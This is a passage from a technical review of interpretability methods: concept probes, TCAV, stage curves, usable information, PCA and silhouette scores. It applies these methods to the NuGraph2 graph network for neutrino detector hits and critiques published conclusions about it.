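Concepts built from output labels can also give a one-sided picture of a network. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, compared two concepts in small image networks. They built "snake" from 17 of the classes that the networks had learned to predict. The other concept was a change from fine to coarse detail across an edge, which they built from pictures that strongly activated certain neurons in a different network. Probe accuracy for snakes rose throughout the network, while accuracy for the change in detail peaked in the middle layers and then fell. The second curve is rough, since it rests on only 20 validation pictures, but the contrast makes sense. Training pushes a network to keep its classes distinct up to the output, but the network can discard an intermediate feature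 after using it. All three of NuGraph2's test concepts come from its output classes, so they are unlikely to reveal a feature that the network uses and then discards.

Schnoor and colleagues explain that the accuracy of TCAV's classifier indicates whether the network encodes the concept, and the sensitivities indicate whether the network uses it for a prediction. A decoder probe measures only whether the network encodes the concept.

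An investigator could try to add the second measurement to NuGraph2's probes, but not every concept loss supplies a direction. For track separation, a five-output probe does supply one, because

ln(p_MIP / p_HIP) = (w_MIP − w_HIP) · h + constant

where w_MIP and w_HIP are the probe's weights for the two classes. The vector w_MIP − w_HIP then plays the part of a CAV. Track detection adds probabilities before comparing them, which generally makes the boundary between "track" and "not track" curved, so no single direction is at right angles to it. The investigator would have to fit a separate two-class probe.

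The TCAV score would also be uninformative at NuGraph2's last stage. The semantic decoder there is linear, so the gradient of the MIP score, and therefore the sensitivity, is the same for every hit. The TCAV score could then only be 0 or 1. The size of the sensitivity would be more useful.

### Whether the direction matches the concept

A classifier can separate two sets of pictures very well and still give the wrong direction for the concept. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) attribute this to the classifier cancelling out unrelated variation. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, and stripes raise the first by 1 and leave the second unchanged. The true direction for stripes is then (1, 0). Differences in brightness move both numbers together, with equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, so the classifier can use the second number to estimate brightness and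 correct the first for it. The direction that best separates the pictures is therefore (1, −0.8), 39 degrees from the true one.

This can reverse the sign of a sensitivity. If the gradient of the zebra score is (0.5, 1), the sensitivity is 0.5 along the true direction but 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 along the classifier's direction, before scaling to length 1. Stripes would then seem to lower the zebra score. Pahde and colleagues avoid the problem by subtracting the average representation of the pictures without the concept from the average of those with it, which gives (1, 0) in this example.

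They tested both methods on three datasets in which they knew the true direction. At every convolutional layer of an image network, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction, while the classifier separated the pictures better. They recommend the difference of averages for measuring sensitivity and suggest that a classifier may be better for detecting whether a concept is present. A decoder probe only detects whether a concept is present, so the tilt in the classifier's direction is not a problem for it.

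Averaging doesn't help when another feature regularly accompanies the concept. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on artificial pictures in which triangles were the only red shapes, though triangles could have other colours. For the class "striped triangle", TCAV gave high scores to stripes, triangles and red. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained a striped triangle, so it probably did not depend on red. It could still have used red as evidence of a triangle without making mistakes, because every red shape was a triangle.

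In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how much a classifier can rely on things that often appear with an object instead of on the object itself. They fitted probes for 148 kinds of object, such as horses and cars, to the representations of an image network called ResNet50. They trained each probe on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. They then trained a second probe, using as positive examples 50 pictures without the object that the first probe had wrongly classified as containing it.

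On new pictures, the ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the second probes 74%. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. For comparison, the similarity between the directions for sinks and toilets was 0.44. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a probe has found the intended concept.

The experiment doesn't show that the ordinary probes relied mainly on the background. The first probe was used to choose the examples for the second, which would make the two similar whatever features the first one used. Some of the wrongly classified pictures may also have shared real features with the object, as a cow shares legs and fur with a horse.

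A second test addresses the background more directly. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues kept the objects in the test pictures but replaced everything around them with parts of unrelated pictures. In this table, the third method uses outlines of the objects to fit a direction that responds inside the outline and not outside it:

| How the direction was found | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy with new backgrounds |
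|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 83% | 55% |
| Difference of averages | 80% | 54% |
| Object outlines | 63% | 59% |

With new backgrounds, the first two methods did only slightly better than guessing. Some of the drop may come from the edited pictures looking strange, but the visualisations suggest that the methods also relied on the background. The classifier for cars responded to roads and vegetation, and the one for buildings often responded to an upper corner of the picture, where there is usually sky. Giving a feature the same weight wherever it appears helped somewhat, raising the outline method to 61% on new backgrounds and the classifier to 57%.

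The pictures used for testing can mislead in the same way. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a skin-cancer network on pictures without microscope-lens artefacts. They then added the artefact to test pictures and made it more and more common among the melanomas. The network could not have learned a link between the artefact and melanoma, yet the importance that a linear probe assigned to the artefact rose with the correlation, up to 12% of the total for all the concepts tested.

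Their alternative, ICON, considers all the concepts together and calculates how much of the variation in a layer's representations each one explains. When several concepts could explain the same variation, ICON attributes it to the strongest, which could undervalue a weaker concept that the network does use. ICON attributed less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers to the artefact. In simulations with known answers, its average errors at two internal layers were still 0.34 and 0.22, on a scale where 0 is exact agreement and 1 is complete disagreement, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of the other methods.

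Defining a concept by labels avoids the bias of choosing examples by hand, but correlations in the data remain. For example, Michel electrons appear at the ends of muon tracks, so NuGraph2's Michel probe could achieve a low loss by recognising the end of a track rather than anything specific to the electron. Investigators could check this by comparing the probe's output on Michel hits with its output on the last few hits of MIP tracks that have no Michel electron. A high Michel probability for both groups would mean that the probe had learned to detect where Michel electrons occur, not the electrons themselves.

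## Following a concept from stage to stage

A stage curve plots a concept loss against the probe's position in the network. To make one, an investigator fits a separate probe at every stage, keeping the examples, the concept and the type of probe the same. A falling curve means the concept is becoming easier to decode, a rising curve means it is becoming harder, and a flat curve means further stages make little difference for a probe of that type.

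### Curves from image networks

Alain and Bengio plotted early curves of this kind, using the share of wrong predictions instead of a loss. One of their networks was ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and has 16 blocks in four groups. They put one probe on the input and one after each block:

| Position | Probe error | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.99 | 3 |
| Blocks 1 to 3 | 0.94 falling to 0.88 | 256 |
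| Blocks 4 to 7 | 0.87 falling to 0.76 | 512 |
| Blocks 8 to 13 | 0.77 falling to 0.51 | 1,024 |
| Blocks 14 to 16 | 0.41 falling to 0.31 | 2,048 |

Random guessing would give an error of 0.999. The error rose only once, from 0.76 to 0.77, between the seventh and eighth blocks. This regularity surprised Alain and Bengio, because training rewards a network for making the classes linearly separable only at its last layer.

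The last column shows a weakness in the comparison. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the whole picture, which left 256 numbers after the first block and 2,048 after the last. The later probes therefore had more inputs, which may account for part of the improvement. NuGraph2's representations have the same size at every stage, so its curves don't have this problem.

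Alain and Bengio also used probes to find a fault. They built a 128-layer network to recognise handwritten digits, which was far too deep to train normally, and added a connection that carried the input past the first half. The network could then learn the task, and the fault did not show in its loss. But the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the first half, even though its weights were not zero.

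Networks with more general training have less regular curves. In nearly every task that *Layer by Layer* (2025) examined, some intermediate layer of a language model did better than the last one, by 2% to 16% on average. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in several types of task, performance improves up to the middle layers, gets worse, then recovers near the top. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, point out that Alain and Bengio's networks had learned a single task. The last layer may be best for that task, but it need not be best for the many other tasks people give a general model. NuGraph2 is closer to Alain and Bengio's case, because all three of its test concepts come from the labels it learned to predict.

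### Why later probes do better

The improvement with depth seems to conflict with a theorem. Let y be an example's class, x the input, and h a representation that the network computes from x. The mutual information I(y; x) is the average amount by which knowing x reduces the uncertainty about y. According to the data processing inequality,

I(y; h) ≤ I(y; x)

Each layer works only from the output of earlier ones, so information about the class can only stay the same or shrink as it passes through the network. Yet the probe error in ResNet-50 fell from 0.99 to 0.31.

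The explanation is that mutual information assumes unlimited computing power, so the hexadecimal code for Alain and Bengio's lion counts for at least as much as the picture. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, instead measure information relative to a set V of permitted predictors:

H_V(Y | X) = lowest average of −ln f[x](y) that any predictor f in V can achieve

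H_V(Y | ∅) = the same, for predictors that receive no input

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Here f[x](y) is the probability that f assigns to the correct class y given x. The last quantity is the usable information, which equals mutual information if V contains every possible function.

For a linear probe, V contains every choice of the weights W and constants b. The probe's loss on new examples estimates H_V(Y | X), while H_V(Y | ∅) is the loss from predicting the overall class frequencies every time. So when a stage curve drops, the information that a linear probe can use rises by the same amount.

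*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can have high total information but low usable information if it encodes the class in a very nonlinear way. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, a and b, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the class depends on whether they are equal. No linear probe can achieve a lower loss than guessing, which is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so the usable information is zero. Now suppose the next layer outputs the product ab, which is 1 if the numbers are equal and −1 if not. A linear probe on ab can reach a loss of almost zero. The usable information has risen from 0 to about 0.69, even though the layer has discarded the separate values of a and b.

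Later stages can also have an advantage when examples are scarce. In *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, Turgeman and Tirer (2025) studied a classifier that estimates the centres of two classes from N examples of each and assigns a new example to the nearer centre. With unlimited examples, it would be the best possible classifier, so processing the input could not improve it. They proved that for any finite N, some processing reduces the error.

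Suppose each class forms a round cloud, the centres are four standard deviations apart, and N is 50. Their approximate formula gives an error of 14% in 1,000 dimensions. If a processing step reduces the dimensions to 100 but keeps the direction that separates the centres, the error drops to 3.8%. If the centres were known perfectly, the error would be 2.3% in both cases. The discarded dimensions contained only noise, which made the centres harder to estimate.

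An investigator can check for this effect by refitting the probes with more and more examples. If the difference between two stages shrinks, it was at least partly due to a shortage of data.

### What message passing changes

In an image network, every stage is a new description of the same picture. In a graph network, a probe on a single node receives a representation that depends on more of the graph after each step. For hit *i* after *k* message-passing steps, the inequality becomes

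I(y_i; h_i^(k)) ≤ I(y_i; measurements of all hits that can reach *i* within *k* steps)

The right-hand side can grow with *k*. A single hit's representation can gain information even though the event as a whole does not. For example, the charge and width of one hit may not be enough to tell a Michel electron from a muon. After a step or two, the hit's representation can also reflect the direction and charge of nearby hits.

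A curve in a graph network may therefore fall either because the node has received new information or because the network has arranged the old information better. The same ambiguity affects other graph networks. Pelletreau-Duris, van Bakel and Cochez (2024), in *Do Graph Neural Network States Contain Graph Properties?*, expected early layers to favour local properties, such as a node's number of neighbours, and later layers to favour properties of the whole graph. They trained networks to distinguish artificial graphs that contained both a 3-by-3 grid and a small house-shaped figure from those that contained only one of the two.

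A grid contains four squares and a house contains one, so counting five squares solves the task. The number of squares consistently scored best among the properties Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues probed, which is good evidence that the networks had found the intended solution. It doesn't show how much of the improvement from layer to layer came from access to more of the graph and how much came from further processing.

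### Separating new information from better arrangement

An extra probe at each stage would help to separate the two causes. Besides the linear probe, an investigator could fit a much stronger one, with several layers of its own, to the representation just before a message-passing step. Because it receives nothing from the hit's neighbours, it can only make better use of what the hit already has. The improvement at step *k* then splits into two parts:

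L_linear(k−1) − L_linear(k) = [L_linear(k−1) − L_strong(k−1)] + [L_strong(k−1) − L_linear(k)]

Suppose the linear loss falls from 0.50 before the step to 0.30 after it, and the strong probe's loss before the step is 0.42. Rearranging the old information can account for at most 0.08 of the improvement, so at least 0.12 must come from new information. If the strong probe's loss before the step were 0.25 instead, the step might have added no useful information.

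If the strong probe is too simple or is trained on too few examples, its loss will be too high and this split will overstate the contribution of new information. The investigator should therefore keep enlarging the probe and its training data until the loss on new hits stops falling.

The strong probe should also receive the hit's four original measurements. NuGraph2 attaches these again at the start of every step, so the representations between steps don't have to preserve them. A probe without them might show a loss of information about charge, even though the next step will receive the charge. The last stage is different because its decoders receive only the representation.

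*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) introduces a way to measure what a representation adds to a baseline. The method trains one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the representation together, then compares how well the two probes perform. In the paper's study of language models, the baseline was a vector for each word that did not depend on context, and one of the properties tested was the word's part of speech.

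Ordinary probing of a model called ELMo measured an advantage over the baseline of 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing measured 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the apparent decline between layers came from the second layer losing information that the word vector already supplied. In another model, RoBERTa, information about parts of speech also lasted into much deeper layers than ordinary probing had indicated.

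For NuGraph2, the natural baseline would be a hit's four measurements. A baseline would matter most for track separation, since charge alone may distinguish many MIP hits from HIP hits. Conditional probing would show what each stage adds beyond what charge provides, but not whether the stage added new information or arranged existing information better, because both can improve on the baseline.

Investigators could also place probes inside a message-passing step. Odonnat and colleagues tested probe positions in image networks across 270 combinations of model and dataset. The best position was an activation inside the block in 64.8% of cases and the block's output in only 5.9%. That activation usually contains more numbers than the output, which may explain part of its success. In NuGraph2, a probe between the two halves of a step would show how much the loss falls after the exchange within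 each plane and how much after the exchange between planes.

### NuGraph2's curves

Voetberg and colleagues plotted the probes' loss at each stage for their three concepts. All three losses decline roughly exponentially, including the loss for Michel electrons, which the probes classify relatively poorly. None of the curves turns upward or starts falling again after leveling off. For track recognition, the loss is roughly stable by the second message-passing step.

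An exponential decline has the form

L_k = L_∞ + A r^k

where L_k is the loss after *k* steps, L_∞ is the level it approaches, A is the total possible improvement, and r is the fraction of that improvement still to come after each step. If r is 0.5, 75% of the improvement has taken place after two steps and 97% after five. If r is 0.7, the figures are 51% and 83%.

Such a curve never becomes completely flat, so where it plateaus depends on the definition of a plateau. With r = 0.5, the curve reaches 75% of its total improvement at step two but does not reach 90% until step four. Voetberg and colleagues identify a plateau point for each concept but give no rule for finding it. The exponential shape is also uncertain, because the formula has three adjustable numbers and NuGraph2 has at most six stages to fit them to.

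Voetberg and colleagues infer from these curves that more message passing would bring diminishing gains and that NuGraph2 needs mostly local information. They also infer that a concept as easy as tracks might be the easiest to overlearn.

### Comparing curves for different concepts

Voetberg and colleagues call tracks the easiest concept because the probes need the fewest steps to reach a plateau. But the number of steps can depend on the scale of the loss. Suppose the losses for two concepts can fall by 0.2 and 2.0 in total, and each step removes half of the remaining drop. If the plateau begins at the first step that improves the loss by less than 0.02, the first concept reaches it at step four and the second at step seven. The second concept seems harder even though the two curves have the same shape.

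The loss from guessing class frequencies, which is Xu and colleagues' H_V(Y | ∅), gives a fairer scale. Suppose that 80% of hits belong to tracks, that 85% of these are MIP, and that 1% of all hits are Michel. For track detection, the baseline is

−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.50

For track separation it is 0.42. A probe that always predicts the class frequencies has a loss of −ln 0.01 = 4.61 on true Michel hits, nearly three times the 1.61 it would have if it gave every class equal probability.

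Dividing each loss by its baseline makes the curves easier to compare. If the track-detection loss falls from 0.30 to 0.10, it goes from 40% below its baseline to 80% below. If the Michel loss falls from 2.50 to 1.20, the drop is more than six times as large, but the loss only goes from 46% below its baseline to 74% below.

The Michel baseline is a special case because it counts only Michel hits, which leaves no uncertainty for a probe to remove under Xu and colleagues' definition. The figure of 4.61 makes sense only as the score of a probe choosing among all five classes.

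Baselines also change with the data. In a May 2023 talk, Hewes reported that showers made up more than half of the hits in NuGraph2's training data and Michel electrons less than 1%. In the data for the version that Aurisano and colleagues published in 2024, MIP was the most common class. A probe loss that is good on one dataset could therefore be poor on the other.

NuGraph2's encoder provides a second useful baseline because it processes each hit separately. The loss there measures how well a linear probe can decode the concept from the hit's own measurements, and any later improvement comes from message passing. Voetberg and colleagues use the plateau as their reference point. This works for comparing how quickly the curves settle, but it doesn't show how well the probes do in the end. A curve may flatten early because the concept is already easy to decode, or because the network has failed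 to encode it and the loss never improves.

### Whether more steps would help

Voetberg and colleagues conclude that little remains to encode about the relationship between HIP and MIP after the track curve levels off, and that more layers or operations would not improve accuracy. The evidence is fairly good for track detection within the existing network, since three further steps bring little improvement. But track detection does not measure how well the network tells HIP from MIP. The two losses are separate terms in the chain rule, so one can level off while the other keeps falling.

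A plateau can also be temporary. In ResNet-50, the probe errors after the second, third and fourth blocks were 0.89, 0.88 and 0.87, but the remaining blocks brought the error down to 0.31. NuGraph2's longer plateau makes a late improvement less likely but does not rule it out.

A more serious problem is that the curves describe a network trained to answer after exactly five steps. A network with seven steps could develop different representations from the first step onwards, because training would adjust all seven together. The direct test is to train networks with different numbers of steps and compare their final accuracy. Voetberg and colleagues say they determined the number of steps empirically, but they give no accuracies for networks with other numbers of steps, such as four or six.

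There is better evidence about other operations, and it counts against their conclusion. Grizzi and colleagues gave NuGraph2 four extra features for each hit: its number of edges, the distance to its nearest neighbour, and two measures of whether the hit lies on a straight line with its neighbours. For the wire number, the last kind of feature is

Δwire = 2 × wire_i − wire_j1 − wire_j2

where j1 and j2 are the two hits nearest to hit *i*. In the middle of a track with hits on wires 100, 101 and 102, the result is 202 − 100 − 102 = 0. If a track starts at wire 100 and the nearest hits are on wires 101 and 102, the result is 200 − 101 − 102 = −3. The feature can therefore pick out the end of a track as well as a bend.

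In this table, precision is the share of the hits given a label that deserve it, and recall is the share of a class's true hits that the network finds:

| Class | Precision before and after | Recall before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MIP | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.97, 0.97 |
| HIP | 0.90, 0.91 | 0.93, 0.94 |
| Michel | 0.60, 0.64 | 0.75, 0.78 |

All four features come from positions and edges already in the graph, so they added no new information. NuGraph2 had not been making full use of what it had. The gain for HIP is small, as expected if the network already handled tracks well. The gain for Michel electrons is larger, which shows that a gradually flattening curve doesn't mean a concept is close to its limit.

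NuGraph3 offers weak evidence on the other side. Its particle and interaction nodes give hits much more context than extra steps in NuGraph2 would, but Hewes reports that it can reproduce NuGraph2's performance in labelling and filtering hits, and does not report an improvement on the same labels. We would expect this if NuGraph2 already had most of the context it needed. However, the NuGraph3 results are work in progress, and the network had to learn several tasks at once.

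### How far one step reaches

Voetberg and colleagues infer that NuGraph2 needs mostly local information, by which they mean local in terms of connections between nodes, which differs from distance in the detector. Five edges between hits on adjacent wires cover only about 15 millimetres. But when a hub has edges to a whole track, any two hits on that track are two steps apart, even if the track crosses 300 wires and is nearly a metre long.

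The nexus extends the reach further, so after a single step a hit's representation can reflect its own neighbours, the matching hits in the other two planes, and the neighbours of those hits.

The levelling off at step two may therefore occur because nearby hits are enough to recognise a track, or because the hubs have spread information along the whole track by then. NuGraph2's designers expected it to distinguish MIP from HIP partly by track length, which would require information from far away.

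Experiments with the edges don't settle the question, because none of them removed only the long edges. In the poster *NuGraph2* (2024), Cerati, Voetberg and colleagues concluded from the edge-removal test that both short and long edges matter, but that test kept edges of both kinds. Voetberg and colleagues also found that randomly rewiring the graph or randomly deleting edges made the network less accurate.

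Stage curves could help here if investigators plotted them separately for hits with an edge to a hub and hits without one. Both curves should level off at about the same step if nearby hits are enough, but the curve for hits without that edge should level off later if the hubs matter. The comparison should use hits from similar parts of similar tracks, since hits near a hub may also be easier or harder to classify for other reasons.

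Voetberg and colleagues instead concluded from their silhouette scores at the same steps that a hit's immediate neighbours are not useful for classification.

They also infer from the probes that information from up to five steps away does not harm these concepts. However, repeated message passing can make neighbouring nodes too similar to tell apart, and Voetberg and colleagues warn that this may happen where the graph is dense. Each point on a curve is an average over many hits, so improvement in the sparse parts of events could hide a decline in the crowded parts. Separate curves for crowded regions would be a stronger test.

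The result may also depend on how closely the test data resemble the training data. Odonnat and colleagues fitted probes to ordinary pictures and tested them on pictures with added noise, blur and other distortions. As the distortions became more severe, the best layer moved earlier in the network. Cerati and colleagues report that NuGraph2, which was trained on simulated neutrino interactions, appeared to reject too many shower hits as background in its first tests on real MicroBooNE data. On real data, a stage curve might rise in the last steps even though it keeps falling on simulated events.

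### Whether easy concepts lead to overlearning

Voetberg and colleagues suggest that tracks might be the easiest concept to overlearn because they are the easiest to identify. The stage curves neither support nor refute this. A network has overlearned a concept, in the usual sense, if it fits the training examples closely but does worse on new ones. Overlearning develops during training, whereas a stage curve follows one finished network from its first stage to its last. A concept could be decodable by the second stage even in a network that generalises perfectly.

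To test for overlearning, an investigator would need to compare the track loss on training events and on events that NuGraph2 had never seen. It would also help to save copies of the network during its 80 passes through the training data and plot a curve for each, as Alain and Bengio did at four points in training Inception v3. If the track loss kept falling on the training events but began to rise on the new ones, NuGraph2 would be overlearning tracks. The stage where the gap first appeared would show where in the network the problem began.

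Overlearning could also mean that the network labels too many hits as tracks. NuGraph2's errors show little sign of this. In Grizzi and colleagues' baseline results, 99% of the hits it labelled MIP were MIP. In the crowded event with 477 wrong labels, Aurisano and colleagues' counts show that it put 151 track hits into non-track classes and only 60 non-track hits into track classes. This is a single, unusually difficult event, but its errors between track and non-track classes are mostly the opposite of those this kind of overlearning would produce.

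## Comparison with pictures and clusters in the latent space

Before using probes, Voetberg and colleagues ran the trained NuGraph2 network up to a chosen stage and checked whether hits of the same class lay close together in its latent space. They drew nearly opposite conclusions from this test and from the probes.

### Principal components and silhouettes

With five blocks of 64 features, each hit's representation is a point in a 320-dimensional space. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces the number of dimensions. It finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. A hit's first principal component is its position along the first direction:

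first component = v_1 · (h − average h)

where h is the hit's representation and v_1 is the direction, scaled to length 1. Keeping the first 30 components turns 320 numbers into 30. No other linear projection to 30 dimensions preserves more of the variance, as de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues explain in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025). PCA ignores the class labels, so it may keep a direction that has nothing to do with the classes and drop one that separates them.

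The silhouette score measures how well a group holds together. For one point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its own group. Let b be its average distance to the points of another group, using whichever other group gives the smallest average. Then

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If a is 4 and b is 5, the score is 0.2. If a is 5 and b is 4, the point is closer to another group than to its own and the score is −0.2. A group's score is the average over its points. By a common rule of thumb, an average above 0.7 indicates strong clusters and an average of 0.25 to 0.5 weak ones.

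### NuGraph2's scores

Voetberg and colleagues reduced the representations at each stage to 30 principal components and plotted the first two, coloring each hit by its true class. They computed silhouettes from all 30 components, using a quarter of the reserved validation data and treating each class as a group. Memory limits determined the size of the sample and the number of components. These are the average scores across the three wire planes:

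| Class | Encoder | Step 1 | Step 3 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIP | 0.0085 | 0.0052 | 0.0065 | 0.0122 |
| MIP | 0.0064 | 0.0056 | 0.0079 | 0.0113 |
| Shower | 0.0078 | 0.0060 | 0.0064 | 0.0103 |
| Michel | 0.0098 | 0.0059 | 0.0055 | 0.0034 |
| Diffuse | 0.0121 | 0.0047 | 0.0060 | 0.0118 |
| Background | 0.0088 | 0.0049 | 0.0080 | 0.0106 |

Every class scores lower after the first message-passing step than after the encoder. By step five, four classes score higher than they did after the encoder, and the diffuse class is nearly back to its encoder score. The Michel class has kept falling, to about a third of its encoder score.

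All 24 values are very close to zero on a scale from −1 to 1. Even the highest, 0.0122, means that a typical HIP hit is only about 1.2% closer to other HIP hits than to the nearest other class. Voetberg and colleagues did not expect perfect clusters after such a reduction, so they interpreted the changes in the scores instead of their level. But they report no margin of error, and the changes are tiny too. Shuffling the labels and recomputing the scores many times would show how much a score can vary by chance, which is especially important for Michel electrons because they are so rare.

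Voetberg and colleagues argue that the scores support the choice of five steps because improvements diminish from the fourth step to the last, and because the clusters improve greatly between the third and the fifth. The table has no row for step four, so readers can't use it to check the first claim. The second could equally be a reason to try a sixth step, since a score that is still rising quickly has not reached its limit.

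### Opposite conclusions from the same network

Voetberg and colleagues concluded from the drop after the first step that a hit's immediate neighbours are not useful for classifying it. They interpreted the fall in the Michel score as a failure to encode Michel electrons, and suggested that these rare hits are outweighed by the other classes during message passing.

The probes led the team to the opposite view, that NuGraph2 needs mostly local information, because even the Michel loss falls fastest in the early steps. If immediate neighbours were useless, the first step should have brought little or no improvement.

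Both sets of measurements can be correct, because a silhouette uses ordinary distance, which weights every axis of the latent space equally, while a linear probe learns its weights and can rely on one useful direction and ignore the rest. A message-passing step can therefore make a class easier to decode while making its hits more scattered.

However, the conclusions cannot both be correct, and the probes are better evidence about classification. Like a probe, NuGraph2's linear semantic decoder can ignore irrelevant directions, and it found 75% of the true Michel hits in Grizzi and colleagues' baseline results. It used the same kind of final representations that gave Michel a silhouette score of 0.0034. The network therefore does encode Michel electrons, though possibly less well than other classes.

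### An example in 30 dimensions

Suppose each hit's representation has 30 numbers and the hits belong to two equally common classes. On the first axis, the class centres are 2 units apart and each class has a standard deviation of 0.1. On each of the other 29 axes, both classes have the same centre and a standard deviation of 1.

A linear probe needs only the first axis. A boundary halfway between the centres is ten standard deviations from each, so the probe will practically never make a mistake.

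To estimate the silhouette, start with squared distances. Two hits differ on each of the 29 shared axes by an average squared distance of 2, for a total of 58. The first axis adds 0.02 if the hits belong to the same class and 4.02 if they don't. Typical distances are therefore

within a class: √58.02 = 7.62

between classes: √62.02 = 7.88

and the silhouette is about (7.88 − 7.62)/7.88 = 0.03. On the first axis alone it would have been 0.94. The other 29 axes contain no information about the class, but they make all the distances nearly equal.

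The same calculation shows how a silhouette could fall while a probe improves. Suppose that the standard deviation on the first axis is 1 before a message-passing step and 0.1 after it, and that the step also doubles the standard deviation on the shared axes:

| | Spread on first axis | Spread on other 29 axes | Probe's error rate | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 1 | 1 | 16% | 0.03 |
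| After the step | 0.1 | 2 | Almost 0% | 0.009 |

Something like this could happen in NuGraph2's first step. A hit's neighbours may help identify its class, but they also bring in differences unrelated to class, such as the track's direction or how crowded the area is. These differences would spread out the hits within each class.

The silhouette is also very sensitive to unequal spread. Suppose Michel hits and hits of the nearest other class start with equal spread, and the spread of the Michel hits then grows by 1.3%. The average distance between Michel hits, a, also grows by 1.3%, but their average distance from the other class, b, grows by only about 0.65% because it depends on the spread of both classes. The score drops by roughly 0.0065, about as much as the Michel score fell between the encoder and step five. This is only one possible cause, since nobody has measured the spread of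 the Michel hits, but it could lower the score without the network losing any information about them.

Fitting a probe to the same 30 PCA components used to compute the silhouettes could narrow down the causes of the disagreement. If this probe does much worse than one fitted to the full representation, PCA has discarded useful directions. If it does equally well, the disagreement comes from how the silhouette measures distance.

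### What the largest components leave out

The two-dimensional plots discard more information than the silhouettes do. After the step in the example, the first of the 30 axes is the only useful one. It has a variance of 1.01, while each of the others has a variance of 4, so PCA ranks it last. A plot of the first two components would therefore show both classes as a single cloud. In a representation with 320 numbers, even a reduction to 30 components could lose the useful axis.

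In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) showed that this happens in trained networks. They trained a small network to report two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The trained network reported both perfectly on new examples.

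Just before the output, the first two principal components formed two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. The hard feature barely affected them. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the first two components, the network was still perfectly accurate on the easy feature. Its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which discusses this experiment later, reports that the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance in the representations and the hard feature only about 5%. Yet both mattered to the network's answers. Shifting the representations along the direction for either feature could reverse the network's answer about that feature without changing its answer about the other.

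Rarity has a similar effect. In another of the 2024 experiments, some features appeared in half of the examples and others in only a tenth. The rare features explained less of the variance than common features of equal difficulty, although the network again learned them all perfectly. NuGraph2's Michel hits are far rarer than one in ten, so they might cluster weakly even if the network encoded them well. The comparison is limited because NuGraph2, unlike the network in that experiment, makes many mistakes on Michel hits, and its encoding of them may also be poor.

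These biases have no simple correction. Easy features usually accounted for more of the variance, but in one type of image network, shape accounted for more than color, even though the network learned shape more slowly.

If a straight line separates two classes in a PCA plot, a linear probe can separate them in the full latent space, because each plotted coordinate is a weighted sum of the original ones. But classes that overlap in the plot may not overlap in the full space. In de Bodt and colleagues' PCA plot of human genomes, the first two components captured only 5.8% of the variance, and one population that overlapped with others in the plot was separate from them on the third component.

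### When silhouettes are misleading

Voetberg and colleagues used the silhouette in two ways that Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025) criticise in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*. The score was designed to compare different ways of grouping the same points, such as into three clusters or four. Biologists now often use known labels as the groups and compare scores between different representations of the data. Voetberg and colleagues did both in their NuGraph2 table, with particle classes as the groups and a different representation at each stage.

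Known classes need not form compact, round clusters. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) makes the same point about projections in general. Two representations can keep the same cell types equally distinct and still get different silhouette scores because one has tighter groups. Rautenstrauch and Ohler also constructed cases in which very different arrangements of points had identical silhouette scores.

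They then tested the silhouette score on real cells. Measurements from different laboratories differ for technical reasons, so biologists correct the combined data to bring cells of the same type together without mixing different types. For one set of bone-marrow cells, the score for cell types was almost the same for uncorrected data as for data after a weak correction. For cells from human breast tissue, where the types were already well separated, the score ranked the correction methods as expected. The score is therefore sometimes informative, but it is hard to know in advance when it will be.

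Biologists also use silhouettes to check whether samples from different laboratories have mixed, taking a score near zero as a sign that they have. This can fail because b depends only on the nearest other group. Suppose that two samples from one laboratory overlap, and so do two from another, but the two pairs are far apart. Each sample has a close neighbour, so all four score near zero even though the laboratories remain separate. In the bone-marrow data, versions with stronger technical differences even scored better on this measure. Rautenstrauch and Ohler found that researchers had used silhouette-based measures of mixing in 66 publications in the Nature group's journals alone.

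The same limitation affects NuGraph2. If HIP is the nearest class to MIP, the MIP silhouette depends on the distance between them. Message passing could move both far from showers, which would make tracks much easier to detect but would not raise the MIP silhouette.

Merging MIP and HIP into one group doesn't fully solve this. Suppose all MIP hits are at 0 on a line, all HIP hits are at 4, and all other hits are at 6, with equal numbers of MIP and HIP. A cut at 5 perfectly separates the track hits from the other hits. But a HIP hit is on average 2 units from the other track hits and 2 units from the non-track hits, so its silhouette is zero. A decoder probe handles the merged concept easily because it doesn't require the track hits to be close together.

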